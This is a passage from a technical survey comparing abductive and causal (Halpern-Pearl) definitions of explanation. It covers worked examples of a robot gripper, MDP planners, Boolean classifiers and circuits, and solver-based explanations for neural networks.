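The but-for test does not identify waiting at time 0 as a cause of the robot ending up with nothing, because the model treats waiting and trying as separate variables. If we remove only the waiting, the robot still doesn't try at time 0 and still ends up with nothing. But a rule in the program prevents a pickup from working while the robot waits. Under the contingency that the robot tries at time 0, it therefore gets the object if it does not wait and fails if it does, which is enough for AC2. If the model instead had a single variable for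 the action at time 0, with the values "wait" and "try", waiting would be a but-for cause.

Applied to the same program, Poole's definition gives one minimal explanation of the empty hand, that the attempt at time 1 failed. It leaves out the waiting because the program includes the waiting as a fact, not a choice. The causal definition leaves out the failure at time 1 because the failure is exogenous, though most people would want to hear about both the failure and the waiting.

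In Poole's 1997 format, agents control some of the alternatives, so an abductive explanation can include the robot's waiting. If the robot chooses between waiting and trying at time 0, its empty hand has two minimal explanations. Either it waited and the attempt at time 1 failed, or attempts at both times were bound to fail. Only the first explanation is true in this story.

Under the causal definition, a cause is not necessarily an explanation. The waiting is a fact in the program, so it is true in every context. The asker is therefore treated as already knowing about it, and EX4 excludes it. For an asker who was not watching the robot at time 0, the modeller has to make the waiting depend on an exogenous variable.

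Facts about the scene can also be causes. In another example, a robot that can hold only one object at a time picks up object 1 and so cannot pick up object 2. Finzi and Lukasiewicz show that the initial position of object 1, right next to the robot, is an actual cause of the robot not carrying object 2.

### Why is it not holding B?

A simpler version of this robot lets us calculate both kinds of explanation in full. The robot tries to pick up object A. If its hand is still free afterwards, it tries to pick up object B. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7, independently of the other. The choice space has two alternatives, {A succeeds, A fails} and {B succeeds, B fails}, and the program has two rules:

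- the robot holds A ← A succeeds
- the robot holds B ← the robot does not hold A, and B succeeds

If the robot holds A, it never reaches for B, and "B succeeds" means only that an attempt would have worked.

| Total choice | Probability | Holds A | Holds B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds, B succeeds | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | yes | no |
| A succeeds, B fails | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | yes | no |
| A fails, B succeeds | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | no | yes |
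| A fails, B fails | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | no | no |

Someone sees that the robot is not holding B and asks why. Poole's answer starts from the only explanation of holding B, {A fails, B succeeds}. Its duals are {A succeeds}, with probability 0.7, and {B fails}, with probability 0.3. Both are true with probability 0.21, so at least one is true with probability 0.7 + 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.79, which is the full probability that the robot is not holding B. Given that the robot is not holding B, the two explanations have probabilities 0.7 / 0.79 ≈ 0.89 and 0.3 / 0.79 ≈ 0.38.

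The candidate causal answer is "it was holding A". The asker considers three contexts possible, the ones in which the robot is not holding B. If the attempts to pick up A and B would both succeed, holding A is a but-for cause, because the robot would have picked up B with a free hand. If A succeeds and B fails, holding A is not even a weak cause. The robot would fail to pick up B even with a free hand, and no contingency can change that, because B's success is exogenous. In the remaining context, the robot is not holding A.

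"It was holding A" is therefore only a partial explanation, with a goodness of 0.49 / 0.70 = 0.7. There is no full explanation, because when both attempts fail (probability 0.09 / 0.79 ≈ 0.11 for this asker), the only cause of the missing B in the model is the missing B itself.

### Making B's success a variable

We can add an endogenous variable that copies the exogenous one, as with the television's unknown fault. Let GB be 1 if the robot's grip works on B and 0 if it doesn't. The robot now holds B if it does not hold A and GB = 1. The robot behaves as before, but contingencies can now change whether an attempt at B would work.

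Either a full hand or a failed grip is enough for "not holding B", just as either match is enough to start the fire. The table shows the results of the 2005 test for weak causes.

| Context | Is "it was holding A" a weak cause? | Is "the grip on B does not work" a weak cause? |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds, B succeeds | yes, by the but-for test | not true here |
| A succeeds, B fails | yes, if the contingency makes the grip work | yes, if the contingency frees the hand |
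| A fails, B fails | not true here | yes, by the but-for test |

In the middle row, AC2(b) holds for both facts because one obstacle always remains. Each fact is now a weak cause wherever it is true, and each is false in one context, so both are full explanations. They match the two abductive explanations, with "it was holding A" in place of "A succeeds".

The goodness of "it was holding A" has risen from 0.7 to 1, but 0.7 is more useful to someone about to act on the explanation. If they take A away so that the robot can try for B, the robot will succeed only 70% of the time. The figure of 1 depends on a contingency in which the grip works, and taking A away doesn't ensure that.

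The two definitions also give different answers to other questions about this robot. Suppose it *is* holding B, and someone asks why. This happens in only one world, so the abductive explanation is {A fails, B succeeds}, with a prior probability of 0.21. The causal definition gives no explanation, because an asker who knows the rules can work out that A's pickup failed and B's succeeded. That leaves only one possible context, so EX4 excludes every candidate explanation. The fire that needed both matches had no explanation for the same reason.

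A bystander who doesn't know which object the robot tries first can still get a causal answer from Halpern and Pearl's general definition. Suppose the bystander considers two models possible, one in which the robot tries A first and one in which it tries B first, and both include a variable for whether the grip works on A. In the second model, the robot may be holding B even though it could have picked up A, so the bystander can't be certain that the grip on A doesn't work. The statement that the grip on A doesn't work, combined with the statement that the robot tries A first, then explains why the robot is holding B. The abductive explanation, by contrast, is the same for every asker.

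### What the answers are good for

Suppose a user wanted B and the robot comes back without it. "It was holding A" is the more useful explanation for them, because it describes a state they can change, and the causal model predicts what will happen if they do. "The pickup of A succeeded" describes a past chance event that they could not control. An engineer who wants to know how often the gripper fails would prefer the second explanation, because the probabilities are attached to the choices. The abductive explanations also cover the 9% of cases where both attempts fail, which the causal model without GB cannot explain.

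A proof tree like the one Vidal proposed for the covid program could serve both people. It would show that the robot is not holding B because it was holding A, and that it was holding A because the pickup of A succeeded.

None of these answers explains why the robot tried A first. That decision is built into the rules, and under both definitions, an explanation in this model can include a rule only if the asker is unsure which model is right. A user who asks "why didn't you bring me B?" may well be asking about that decision.

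### Similar difficulty, different concepts

Eiter and Lukasiewicz compared how hard the two kinds of explanation are to compute. For abduction, they used ordinary propositional logic with the same two conditions as in the wet-shoes example. Deciding whether an explanation exists is equally hard in both cases if every endogenous variable in the causal model has only two values, although the two kinds of explanation seemed to them to be different concepts.

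Complexity theorists call this level of difficulty Σ₂ᴾ. Roughly, a program must find a candidate that has no counterexample, and ruling out counterexamples for even one candidate is a hard search. If endogenous variables can have more than two values, the causal problem moves up to Σ₃ᴾ, the same level as abduction from disjunctive logic programs, whose rules can have conclusions of the form "a or b".

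Because the two kinds of problem are equally hard, a program can convert one into the other in polynomial time. Eiter and Lukasiewicz suggested using this conversion to compute causal explanations with existing abduction software. The conversion doesn't make the two concepts the same, since it may produce an artificial abductive problem whose solution encodes the causal answer. In the robot's own program, "A succeeds" and "it was holding A" remain different explanations.

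### Explaining a planner's choice

To explain why a robot tries A first, we need a model of how it decides. Many robots plan several steps ahead, so the reason for an action may be a reward or danger the robot has not reached yet. Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that explaining a sequence of decisions raises problems that do not arise when explaining a single decision.

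*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) applies Halpern and Pearl's weak causes to planners based on Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process specifies the possible states, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. The planner uses these to calculate a policy, which assigns an action to every state. The paper's causal model represents this calculation, not the physical world. The outcome to be explained is that the policy assigns a certain action to a certain state.

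They use two causal models. In the first, features of the current state, such as the robot's position, are endogenous, while the rewards and transition probabilities are exogenous. In the second, the rewards, transition probabilities and values of states are endogenous. A single action can therefore have four types of explanation, which cite features of the current state, rewards, transition probabilities or possible future states. Changing whether a variable is endogenous or exogenous changes the available explanations, just as adding GB did for the robot's hand.

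Nashed and colleagues also score causes by responsibility. In the basic version of this score, a cause has responsibility 1/(1 + k) if the contingency has to change k other variables. For the robot, "it was holding A" has responsibility 1 if an attempt at B would have worked. If the attempt would have failed, the contingency also has to change GB, so the responsibility is 1/2. Responsibility therefore still distinguishes these two cases when GB is endogenous, while goodness no longer does.

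In one test case, a robot on a grid has to reach one of four goals, worth 80, −50, −40 and 100 points, before it breaks down, and it can stop for repairs on the way. At a certain crossing, the robot turns left. If each repair subtracts 1 point, the rewards at goal 3 (score 0.55) and goal 1 (score 0.30) are both causes of this turn. If each repair instead adds 2 points, the robot still turns left, but only the reward at goal 3 is a cause. The robot now plans to visit the repair station again and again, so it will never reach goal 1, and the reward there makes no difference. Someone who only watched the robot turn left would not notice this change, but the missing cause gives the designer a hint that the rewards are badly chosen.

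### What people made of causal explanations

Nashed and colleagues ran two studies, each with about 200 people, who watched short clips of a simulated car on a highway. In the first study, participants ranked seven explanations for each manoeuvre by how well they would help someone understand the car's behaviour. The causal method produced four of them, each of a different type. Earlier heuristic methods produced the other three, which cited state features, rewards or transition probabilities. For each of these three types, people preferred the causal explanation to the heuristic one.

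In one case, a heuristic method's only explanation for a lane change to the right was that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that the car was about 2 seconds from a collision in that lane and that the right lane was empty. Because the causal explanation included more relevant facts, the ranking doesn't show whether its appeal came from the causal test or from the fuller answer. By type of information, people liked explanations based on the current state best and those based on transition probabilities least. The heuristic explanation based on the current state ranked no lower than the causal ones based on rewards or probabilities.

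In the second study, the researchers told half the participants that they were passengers with no influence on the car, and the other half that they were drivers who could signal that they wanted to take over. Everyone rated how individual explanations affected their trust and understanding, and whether an explanation was necessary. The two groups differed clearly only on explanations that cited possible future states. Trust and understanding correlated at 0.68, but explanations that improved understanding did not always increase trust to the same degree.

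Both studies measured what people said about the explanations. Neither tested whether people could predict the car's next move or work with it better afterwards. Nashed and colleagues also note that self-reported trust is a weak measure and that the simulation was not very realistic.

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues used a tougher comparison in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024). Their system explains an autonomous vehicle's decisions in traffic with many other road users. Participants rated its explanations as highly as good ones written by other people, and the explanations increased participants' trust in autonomous vehicles.

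### Interventions without leaving the logic program

Finzi and Lukasiewicz obtained causes for logic programs by way of causal models, and left open how to define them directly in the logic. *Actual causation in CP-logic* (Vennekens, 2011) gives a direct definition for a related language, in which each rule is a causal law with probabilities for its possible effects. Vennekens argued that this language suits the task better than structural models because it distinguishes default states from deviations and represents the order of events. Halpern adds a similar distinction to causal models with a separate ranking of worlds by normality. *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic* (Beckers and Vennekens, 2014) gives a general definition that has three of Ned Hall's definitions and one of Beckers and Vennekens's own as special cases, so researchers can compare the four directly.

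*"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Kiesel, Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2023) adds "what if" queries to ProbLog, with a procedure and an implementation for answering them. Suppose the robot is holding A, and we ask whether it would be holding B if its hand had been free. The procedure makes two copies of the program, one for what happened and one for the hypothetical case, which share the same chance outcomes. In the first copy the robot holds A, and in the second an intervention empties its hand. The robot then holds B in the second copy whenever B succeeds, so the probability is 0.7. This equals the goodness of "it was holding A" in the model without GB, where no contingency could help and only but-for causes counted.

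Copying the program makes it larger and slower to process. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* presents a method that rewrites the program instead. For the robot's hand, the method removes the rule for holding A and passes the fixed value "not holding A" to the rule for B. In the paper's experiments, it took about 35% less time than using two copies.

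To intervene on a program, we delete every rule whose conclusion is the statement being changed, then add the statement as a fact if the intervention makes it true. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* proves that the resulting predictions make causal sense for programs in which no statement depends on its own negation through a cycle of rules. Poole's programs meet this condition because he allows no cycles.

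The paper's example of what can go wrong involves a doorbell. Anna hears it with probability 2/3 and Kilian with probability 3/4. Each answers the door if they hear the bell and the other does not answer, so if both hear it, either may go. The probability that only Anna hears it is 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, and in that case she answers. The probability that both hear it is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and in that case she answers half the time. Anna therefore answers with probability 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12.

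Now suppose the callers are Martina and Lukas, who get a bar of chocolate only if Anna opens the door. Each eats it if the other does not. When both Anna and Kilian hear the bell, there are three possible worlds: Kilian answers, Anna answers and Martina eats, or Anna answers and Lukas eats. A standard way of assigning probabilities treats these worlds as equally likely, so Anna's chance of answering rises to 1/6 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2. If Martina decides not to eat chocolate, it falls back to 5/12. Her later decision thus appears to affect who answered the door. The paper fixes this by assigning probabilities in causal order, settling who answers the door before who eats the chocolate.

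*How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* also follows Aristotle in treating a causal explanation as a deduction that respects the causal order and starts from premises whose own explanation lies outside the model. A derivation from Poole's choices is such a deduction if the rules run from cause to effect. On this view, "the pickup of A succeeded" is a causal explanation of why the robot is not holding B, even though Halpern and Pearl's definition excludes it.

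All of this assumes that someone knows which way the rules should run. A program that learns its rules from data may find that high blood pressure is more common among patients who take a drug, but this fits a rule in either direction, or a common cause of both. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (Wurm, Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2026) works out when the data leave only one possible causal order. For example, if two statements are independent of each other but both are related to a third, the arrows must point towards the third. General rules also help, because if burning causes smoke for one object, such as a house, the same direction should hold for every other object, such as a cigarette.

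Their method requires the learned rules to have probabilities below 1, because deterministic relationships can create independencies that hide the causal structure. The rules for the robot's hand are deterministic, so the method does not apply to them as they stand. A modeller has to know from the robot's design that a full hand prevents it from picking up B.

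## A small Boolean classifier: explanation as a sufficient set of input features

We know that a trained classifier's input determines its output, and we usually know the input too. Someone who asks why a program rejected their application can look at the form they filled in, so what they want to know is which entries settled the decision.

In work on machine learning, an "abductive explanation" is usually a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output. For a classifier f and an input v, a set of features S is an abductive explanation of f(v) if:

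- f(w) = f(v) for every possible input w that has the same values as v for the features in S, and
- no proper subset of S meets this condition.

Without the second condition, the whole input would always qualify as an explanation, as *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) points out.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, defined these sets under the name "prime-implicant explanations". One of their examples is a classifier that admits or rejects university applicants. It uses four yes-or-no features: work experience, a first application, a pass in the entrance exam and good grades. It rejects a first-time applicant who has work experience but failed the exam and has poor grades. The only explanation is the failed exam and the poor grades, because with those two fixed, no change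 to the rest of the form leads to admission. An applicant with all four features gets in, and this decision has three explanations:

- work experience and good grades
- work experience, a first application and the exam
- a first application, the exam and good grades

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) connected the idea to abduction, using the same two conditions as the wet-shoes example. The classifier, written as a set of constraints, replaces the rules, and its output is the observation. The permitted assumptions are the input's feature values. As *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, these assumptions are always consistent because the actual input has all these values at once.

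Poole's composite choices are guesses about unobserved chance outcomes, so they can be false. In the covid example, person 1 may not have caught the virus from person 2. An abductive explanation over features involves no guess about the case, so all three explanations of the admission are true, and nobody needs probabilities to decide between them.

### Bertossi's circuit

Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, uses a classifier small enough to check by hand. It has four features, each 0 or 1, and its output is

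x1 and (x2 or (not x2 and x3 and x4)).

The output is therefore 1 if x1 = 1 and either x2 = 1 or both x3 and x4 are 1.

For the input 1,0,1,0 (x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0), the output is 0. Bertossi does not consider abduction, but we can find the abductive explanations ourselves. To guarantee an output of 0, we must fix either x1 = 0, or x2 = 0 and at least one of x3 = 0 and x4 = 0. This input has x1 = 1 and x3 = 1, so the only explanation is {x2 = 0, x4 = 0}. Neither value is enough alone, since 1,0,1,1 and 1,1,1,0 both give 1.

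If x1 is 0 instead, the input is 0,0,1,0 and the output is still 0. There are now two explanations, {x1 = 0} and {x2 = 0, x4 = 0}.

### Changes that flip the output

Someone who was refused may also ask what would have had to be different. We can answer with a minimal change, which is a minimal set of features whose values we could change to flip the output while keeping the rest the same.

For the input 1,0,1,0, changing x2 alone or x4 alone flips the output. Changing x1, x3 or both does not, because x2 and x4 are still 0. For 0,0,1,0, we have to change x1, which gives the previous input, and then x2 or x4.

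| Input | Abductive explanations | Minimal changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,0,1,0 | {x2 = 0, x4 = 0} | {x2}, {x4} |
| 0,0,1,0 | {x1 = 0}, {x2 = 0, x4 = 0} | {x1, x2}, {x1, x4} |

Each of the last two columns determines the other. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved that the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal changes, and vice versa. A hitting set, as in Poole's duals, contains at least one element of every set in a collection. In the second row, we can hit both {x1, x2} and {x1, x4} with x1 alone, or with x2 and x4 together. Conversely, we can hit both {x1} and {x2, x4} with x1 plus either x2 or x4.

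If the features we fix include none of those in some minimal change, that change is still possible, so the output is not guaranteed. Fixing at least one feature from every minimal change blocks them all, which guarantees the output.

This relation can expose mistakes, including one in the same paper's example of a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. The user reads an item if it is short and either starts a new thread or has a known author. For a short item that starts a new thread and has a known author, the paper gives "short and new" as the only abductive explanation. If that were right, changing the thread alone would flip the prediction, but the user also reads short follow-ups by known authors. The minimal sets of features whose change can flip the prediction are {length} and {thread, author}. Their minimal hitting sets are {length, thread} and {length,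 author}, so "short and by a known author" is also an abductive explanation.

The tree also illustrates a point from *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), that even models designed to be easy to interpret need explanations. For a short follow-up by a known author, the path through the tree checks the length, the thread and the author, although the length and the author alone determine the prediction.

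### Responsibility

Hana Chockler and Halpern introduced the responsibility score 1/(1 + k), which Nashed and colleagues applied to planners. In Bertossi's version for classifiers, k is the size of a feature's smallest contingency set. A contingency set is a set of other features such that changing them leaves the output the same, but changing the original feature as well flips it. A feature with no contingency set has responsibility 0.

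For the input 1,0,1,0, changing x2 alone flips the output, so the smallest contingency set for x2 is empty and its responsibility is 1/(1 + 0) = 1. The same is true of x4. For the input 0,0,1,0, changing x1 alone does not flip the output. The smallest contingency sets for x1 are {x2} and {x4}, so k = 1 and its responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. For x2 and x4, the smallest contingency set is {x1}, so each also has responsibility 1/2.

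| Feature | Responsibility for 1,0,1,0 | Responsibility for 0,0,1,0 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 |
| x4 | 1 | 1/2 |

The value x3 = 1 scores 0 both times because lowering x3 can never raise the output.

For the input 0,0,1,0, the value x1 = 0 guarantees the output by itself, while x2 = 0 does so only together with x4 = 0. But all three features have the same responsibility, because the score measures how many changes it takes to flip the output. The score suits someone who wants the decision reversed, but someone who wants to know whether the decision would stand if other entries on the form were wrong needs the abductive explanations.

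### Diagnosing a faulty circuit

The hitting-set result goes back to Reiter's work on diagnosing faults. Reiter proposed consistency-based diagnosis, which starts with a model of how each component behaves when it works and an observation that contradicts the assumption that they all work. A diagnosis is a set of components such that assuming exactly these are faulty removes the contradiction.

In Bertossi's example, an and-gate receives 1 and 0, and an or-gate receives the and-gate's output and another input of 1. The or-gate should output 1, but we observe 0. A faulty or-gate could account for this, so the or-gate alone is a minimal diagnosis. The and-gate alone is not a diagnosis, because a working or-gate would still output 1 from its other input. The two gates together are also a diagnosis, but not a minimal one.

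Bertossi connects this to causation by treating "this component is faulty" as a condition that an intervention can switch on. A component is then an actual cause of the malfunction, with a given minimal contingency set, exactly when the component and that set together form a minimal diagnosis. Its responsibility is therefore 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal diagnosis that contains it. The or-gate has responsibility 1 and the and-gate has responsibility 0.

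Bertossi explains a classifier's output in the same way, by assuming that the gates work, pretending that the opposite output was expected, and looking for the fault among the inputs. For the input 1,0,1,0, the minimal diagnoses are {x2} and {x4}, which are also the minimal changes.

His general result, however, applies to models that don't specify how a faulty component behaves. In such models, adding faults to a diagnosis always gives another diagnosis. The same doesn't hold for classifiers. Changing x2 in 1,0,1,0 flips the output to 1, but changing x1 as well flips it back to 0.

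This can produce odd causes. Suppose the output is "a and (not b or c)" and all three inputs are 0. The only minimal set of inputs whose change flips the output is {a}. But changing a and b leaves the output at 0, and changing c as well makes it 1, so c = 0 is an actual cause by Bertossi's definition, with responsibility 1/3. The 2005 Halpern-Pearl test rejects c = 0 because changing a alone, which is only half of the contingency, already flips the output. It rejects the loading of the gun that nobody fired for the same reason.

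### How a solver finds an explanation

A program can find an abductive explanation by deletion. It starts with all features fixed at their actual values and tries to free them one at a time. At each step, a solver searches for a counterexample, an input that matches the values still fixed but gets a different output. If one exists, the program fixes the feature again and keeps it in the explanation. Otherwise, the feature stays free.

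For the input 0,0,1,0, suppose the program starts with x1. It can free x1, because x2 and x4 are still fixed at 0. It cannot free x2 as well, because 1,1,1,0 is a counterexample. It can free x3, but not x4, because 1,0,1,1 is another counterexample. The result is {x2 = 0, x4 = 0}. If it starts with x4 and works backwards, it can free x4, x3 and x2, which leaves {x1 = 0}. Deletion always finds a minimal explanation, but the order determines which one, and that explanation may not be the shortest.

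Finding a shortest explanation is harder. For each counterexample, an explanation must contain at least one feature whose value differs from the input's. Ignatiev and colleagues' program repeatedly tries a smallest set of features that meets this condition for every counterexample found so far. For 0,0,1,0, it first tries the empty set, and the solver might return 1,1,1,0, which shows that the explanation must include x1 or x2. If the program then tries {x2}, the counterexample 1,0,1,1 shows that the explanation must also include x1 or x4. The smallest set that meets both conditions is {x1}, and the solver finds no counterexample to it. This method may need exponentially many solver calls, while deletion needs only one per feature.

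To explain a neural network, we first have to write it as constraints. Ignatiev and colleagues studied networks in which each hidden neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or 0 if the sum is negative. They represent each neuron by linear constraints and a variable that is 1 when the neuron is off and 0 when it is on. A solver for mixed integer linear programs then searches for counterexamples.

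They tested this in 2018 on networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. For datasets with 9 to 32 features, finding an explanation took less than a second on average, and the explanations contained 60.5% of the features. For networks that distinguished two handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels, finding an explanation took about 53 seconds, and the explanations contained 64% of the pixels.

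### Larger networks

Each solver call on a neural network can take exponential time, and an image may need hundreds of calls. Recent systems therefore usually find explanations that guarantee the output only when the free pixels stay within a small range of their actual values.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, also shrink the network. They merge neurons that behave similarly and bound the error this introduces, so any set of pixels sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If the small network is too coarse to determine whether a set is sufficient, the program splits some of the merged neurons again. The method reduced the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. They also tested two popular methods, Anchors and SIS, that check sufficiency by sampling. On each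 of three datasets, at most 25% of the explanations from either method were sufficient.

Many solver calls on large networks run out of time, and the usual method then keeps the pixel in the explanation, although it may be irrelevant. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, instead label such pixels "unknown" and let them vary in later calls, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On their largest network, the usual method took about 4 hours per digit and found no counterexamples, so nobody could tell which pixels in the explanation mattered. With the new definition, a digit took about 74 minutes. The explanations averaged 457 pixels, of which 207 had a counterexample and 249 were unknown.

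In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) free many pixels at once. Testing each pixel separately can't show that a group can be freed together. In the circuit, for 0,0,1,0, we can free x1 or x2, but not both. Their program therefore calculates a bound on the combined effect of the whole group. They used it on a network with residual connections, which let signals skip layers. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network. Of the 1,024 pixels, the program freed an average of about 6 in a single round, 476 over repeated rounds and 241 in its full version.

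| Work | Network | Permitted change to free pixels | Time per image | Share of pixels in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues | one hidden layer, 15 or 20 neurons | any | 53 seconds | 64% |
| De Palma and colleagues | 7 layers, 230,000 activations, 17.2 million parameters | up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 74 minutes | 58% |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | 5 convolutional and 2 linear layers, with residual connections | up to 2/255 | 32 minutes (repeated rounds) | 54% (repeated rounds) |

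The times come from different computers, and the figures for De Palma and colleagues are averages over only three images. According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), verification tools now routinely handle moderately large image networks, but transformers remain a significant challenge. Large language models are transformers, so this kind of guarantee is not yet practical for them.

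### Explanations too long to use

A person learns very little from an explanation that contains more than half of an image, and the same problem occurs with other kinds of data. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a US congressman's party from 16 votes. Its decision about one Republican had 30 explanations, and even the shortest contained nine votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data and found explanations of three to five votes for the same politician. They suggest that their networks may generalize better. But an abductive explanation describes the classifier, not the politician, so the shorter explanations show only that a few votes were enough to determine these networks' predictions.

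*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) notes that for images, the features are single pixels. The order of deletion affects which pixels remain. When Ignatiev and colleagues started deleting from the top left corner, the explanation of a digit consisted mostly of pixels at the bottom of the image. They got more sensible results by first removing pixels far from the centre. De Palma and colleagues suggest looking first at the pixels with counterexamples, which in one image pointed to a recognizable change to the digit. This makes the explanation easier to read, but the guarantee also depends on the unknown pixels.

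We can also shorten an explanation by weakening its guarantee from certainty to high probability. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) describes sets of features that, when fixed, keep the output the same with probability at least δ. Ordinary abductive explanations are the case δ = 1. This probability is the score that Koriche and Bounia use for a single applicant.

Suppose each feature of Bertossi's circuit is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the input is again 1,0,1,0. If we fix x2 = 0, the output is 1 only when the other three features are all 1, so it stays at 0 with probability 7/8. If we fix x4 = 0, the output is 1 only when x1 and x2 are both 1, so it stays at 0 with probability 3/4. With a threshold of δ = 0.85, {x2 = 0} is therefore enough.

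Deletion can miss this shorter answer. If the program first tries to free x4 while x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 1 are still fixed, the output stays at 0 with probability only 1/2, so the program keeps x4. It later frees x1 and x3 and returns {x2 = 0, x4 = 0}, although x4 is no longer needed. Fixing more features can lower the probability, whereas it can never break an ordinary guarantee. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* describes exact computation as unlikely to be practical in general. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) focuses on the simpler case of decision trees.

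### Inputs that never occur

An abductive explanation has to hold for every combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur. Suppose Bertossi's circuit decides on loans, x2 means the applicant has a mortgage, and x4 means they have a bank account. For the refused applicant 1,0,1,0, the explanation includes the lack of a mortgage only because the circuit would approve an applicant with a mortgage but no bank account. If nobody has a mortgage without a bank account, the lack of a bank account is enough to explain the refusal.

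We can add the rule "everyone with a mortgage has a bank account" to the solver's constraints if someone knows the rule and thinks to write it down. Without the rule, the probabilities were 3/4 for {x4 = 0} and 7/8 for {x2 = 0}. If we exclude the applicants the rule makes impossible and treat the rest as equally likely, {x4 = 0} rises to 1 and {x2 = 0} stays at 7/8, so the bank account is now the better short explanation.

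Nobody can write down a complete set of rules for realistic images. Allowing only small changes to the free pixels excludes most absurd images, but it also excludes realistic ones, such as the same digit in different handwriting. If the permitted range is small enough, no change within it affects the output, and the explanation is empty. Boumazouza and colleagues say that no valid explanation exists in that case.

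Even for realistic inputs, the guarantee concerns only the predicted class. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) objects that it doesn't show how confident the classifier is across the inputs an explanation covers, and proposes explanations that also give a guarantee about confidence. The university classifier, for example, admits anyone to whom it assigns a probability of at least 0.5, and it assigns 0.997 to the applicant with all four features. If we keep only the work experience and good grades, the probability never falls below 0.906. If we keep only the first application, the exam and the good grades, it can fall to 0.61. Both sets are abductive explanations of the admission, but the second also covers applicants whom the classifier admits with much less confidence.

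## An image classifier: the revised causal definition

In 2015 and 2016, Halpern changed the test for causes and then revised the causal definition of explanation to use the new test. For many classifiers, the revised definition picks out exactly the same sets of features as abductive explanations do, even though abductive explanations over features do not mention causes.

### Holding facts at their actual values

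The 2005 test lets a contingency move other variables away from their actual values and relies on AC2(b) to exclude false causes, but AC2(b) doesn't exclude them all. The philosopher Brad Weslake described a lamp with three switches, A, B and C, each set to −1, 0 or 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches match. Suppose A is at 1 while B and C are both at −1. The lamp is on because B and C match, whatever A's position. But under the contingency that B moves to 1, the lamp is on if A is at 1 and off if A is at 0. The 2005 test therefore counts A's position as a cause.

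Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, kept AC1 and AC3 but replaced AC2 with a simpler condition:

- **AC2 (2015).** There are values x′ for X, and a set W of other endogenous variables with actual values w, such that [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.

The revised condition requires that changing X prevents the outcome while we hold a set W of other variables, possibly empty, at their actual values. AC2(b) becomes unnecessary because keeping X and W at their actual values changes nothing, so the outcome still occurs. In the lamp example, A's position fails the new test because B and C match each other whatever position A is in.

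To show that Suzy's throw broke the bottle, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit it. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle would then have stayed whole. The same argument does not work for Billy, because Suzy's rock did hit the bottle and we can hold fixed only what actually happened. Halpern thought people already defend the verdict this way, by pointing to whose rock hit.

The new test treats the two forest fires differently. If the fire needs both matches, each match is still a but-for cause. If either match is enough, the forest burns unless both are changed, so the actual cause is now the pair, and each match is only part of a cause.

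| Case | Causes under the 2005 test | Causes under the 2015 test |
|---|---|---|
| Fire that needs both matches | each match | each match |
| Fire that either match can start | each match | the two matches together |
| Antidote in unpoisoned coffee | the antidote; the absence of poison | the antidote and the absence of poison together |
| Lamp with three switches | the positions of A, B and C | the positions of B and C |

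Halpern proved that every part of a cause under the 2015 test is also a cause under the 2005 test. The reverse is false, as switch A shows, so the revision only narrows the set of events that count as a cause or part of one. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate gets none. Under the 2005 test, the two people who voted against the winner are, oddly, also causes of the victory, because if eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, one opponent doing the same would have produced a 9–9 tie. Under the 2015 test, any eight of the winner's supporters together form a cause, and the opponents are not part of any cause.

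What counts as a cause still depends on the choice of variables. For the fire that either match can start, we can add a variable M that is 1 if only arsonist 2's match is lit, and write FB = max(ML1, M). The forest burns in the same cases as before. But M is actually 0, and if we hold it at 0, the forest doesn't burn without match 1. Match 1 is now a cause on its own, and match 2 is no longer part of any cause. Halpern considered this a strength, since including M suggests that we care whether the fire was due to arsonist 1, but someone who wanted to clear arsonist 2 could choose the same model.

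### Enough in every context

Halpern, in *Actual Causality*, his book of 2016, used the new test to define a sufficient cause. *Explaining Image Classifiers*, which he wrote with Chockler, restates the conditions. A set of facts X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in a context if:

- **SC1.** X = x and φ are both true in the context.
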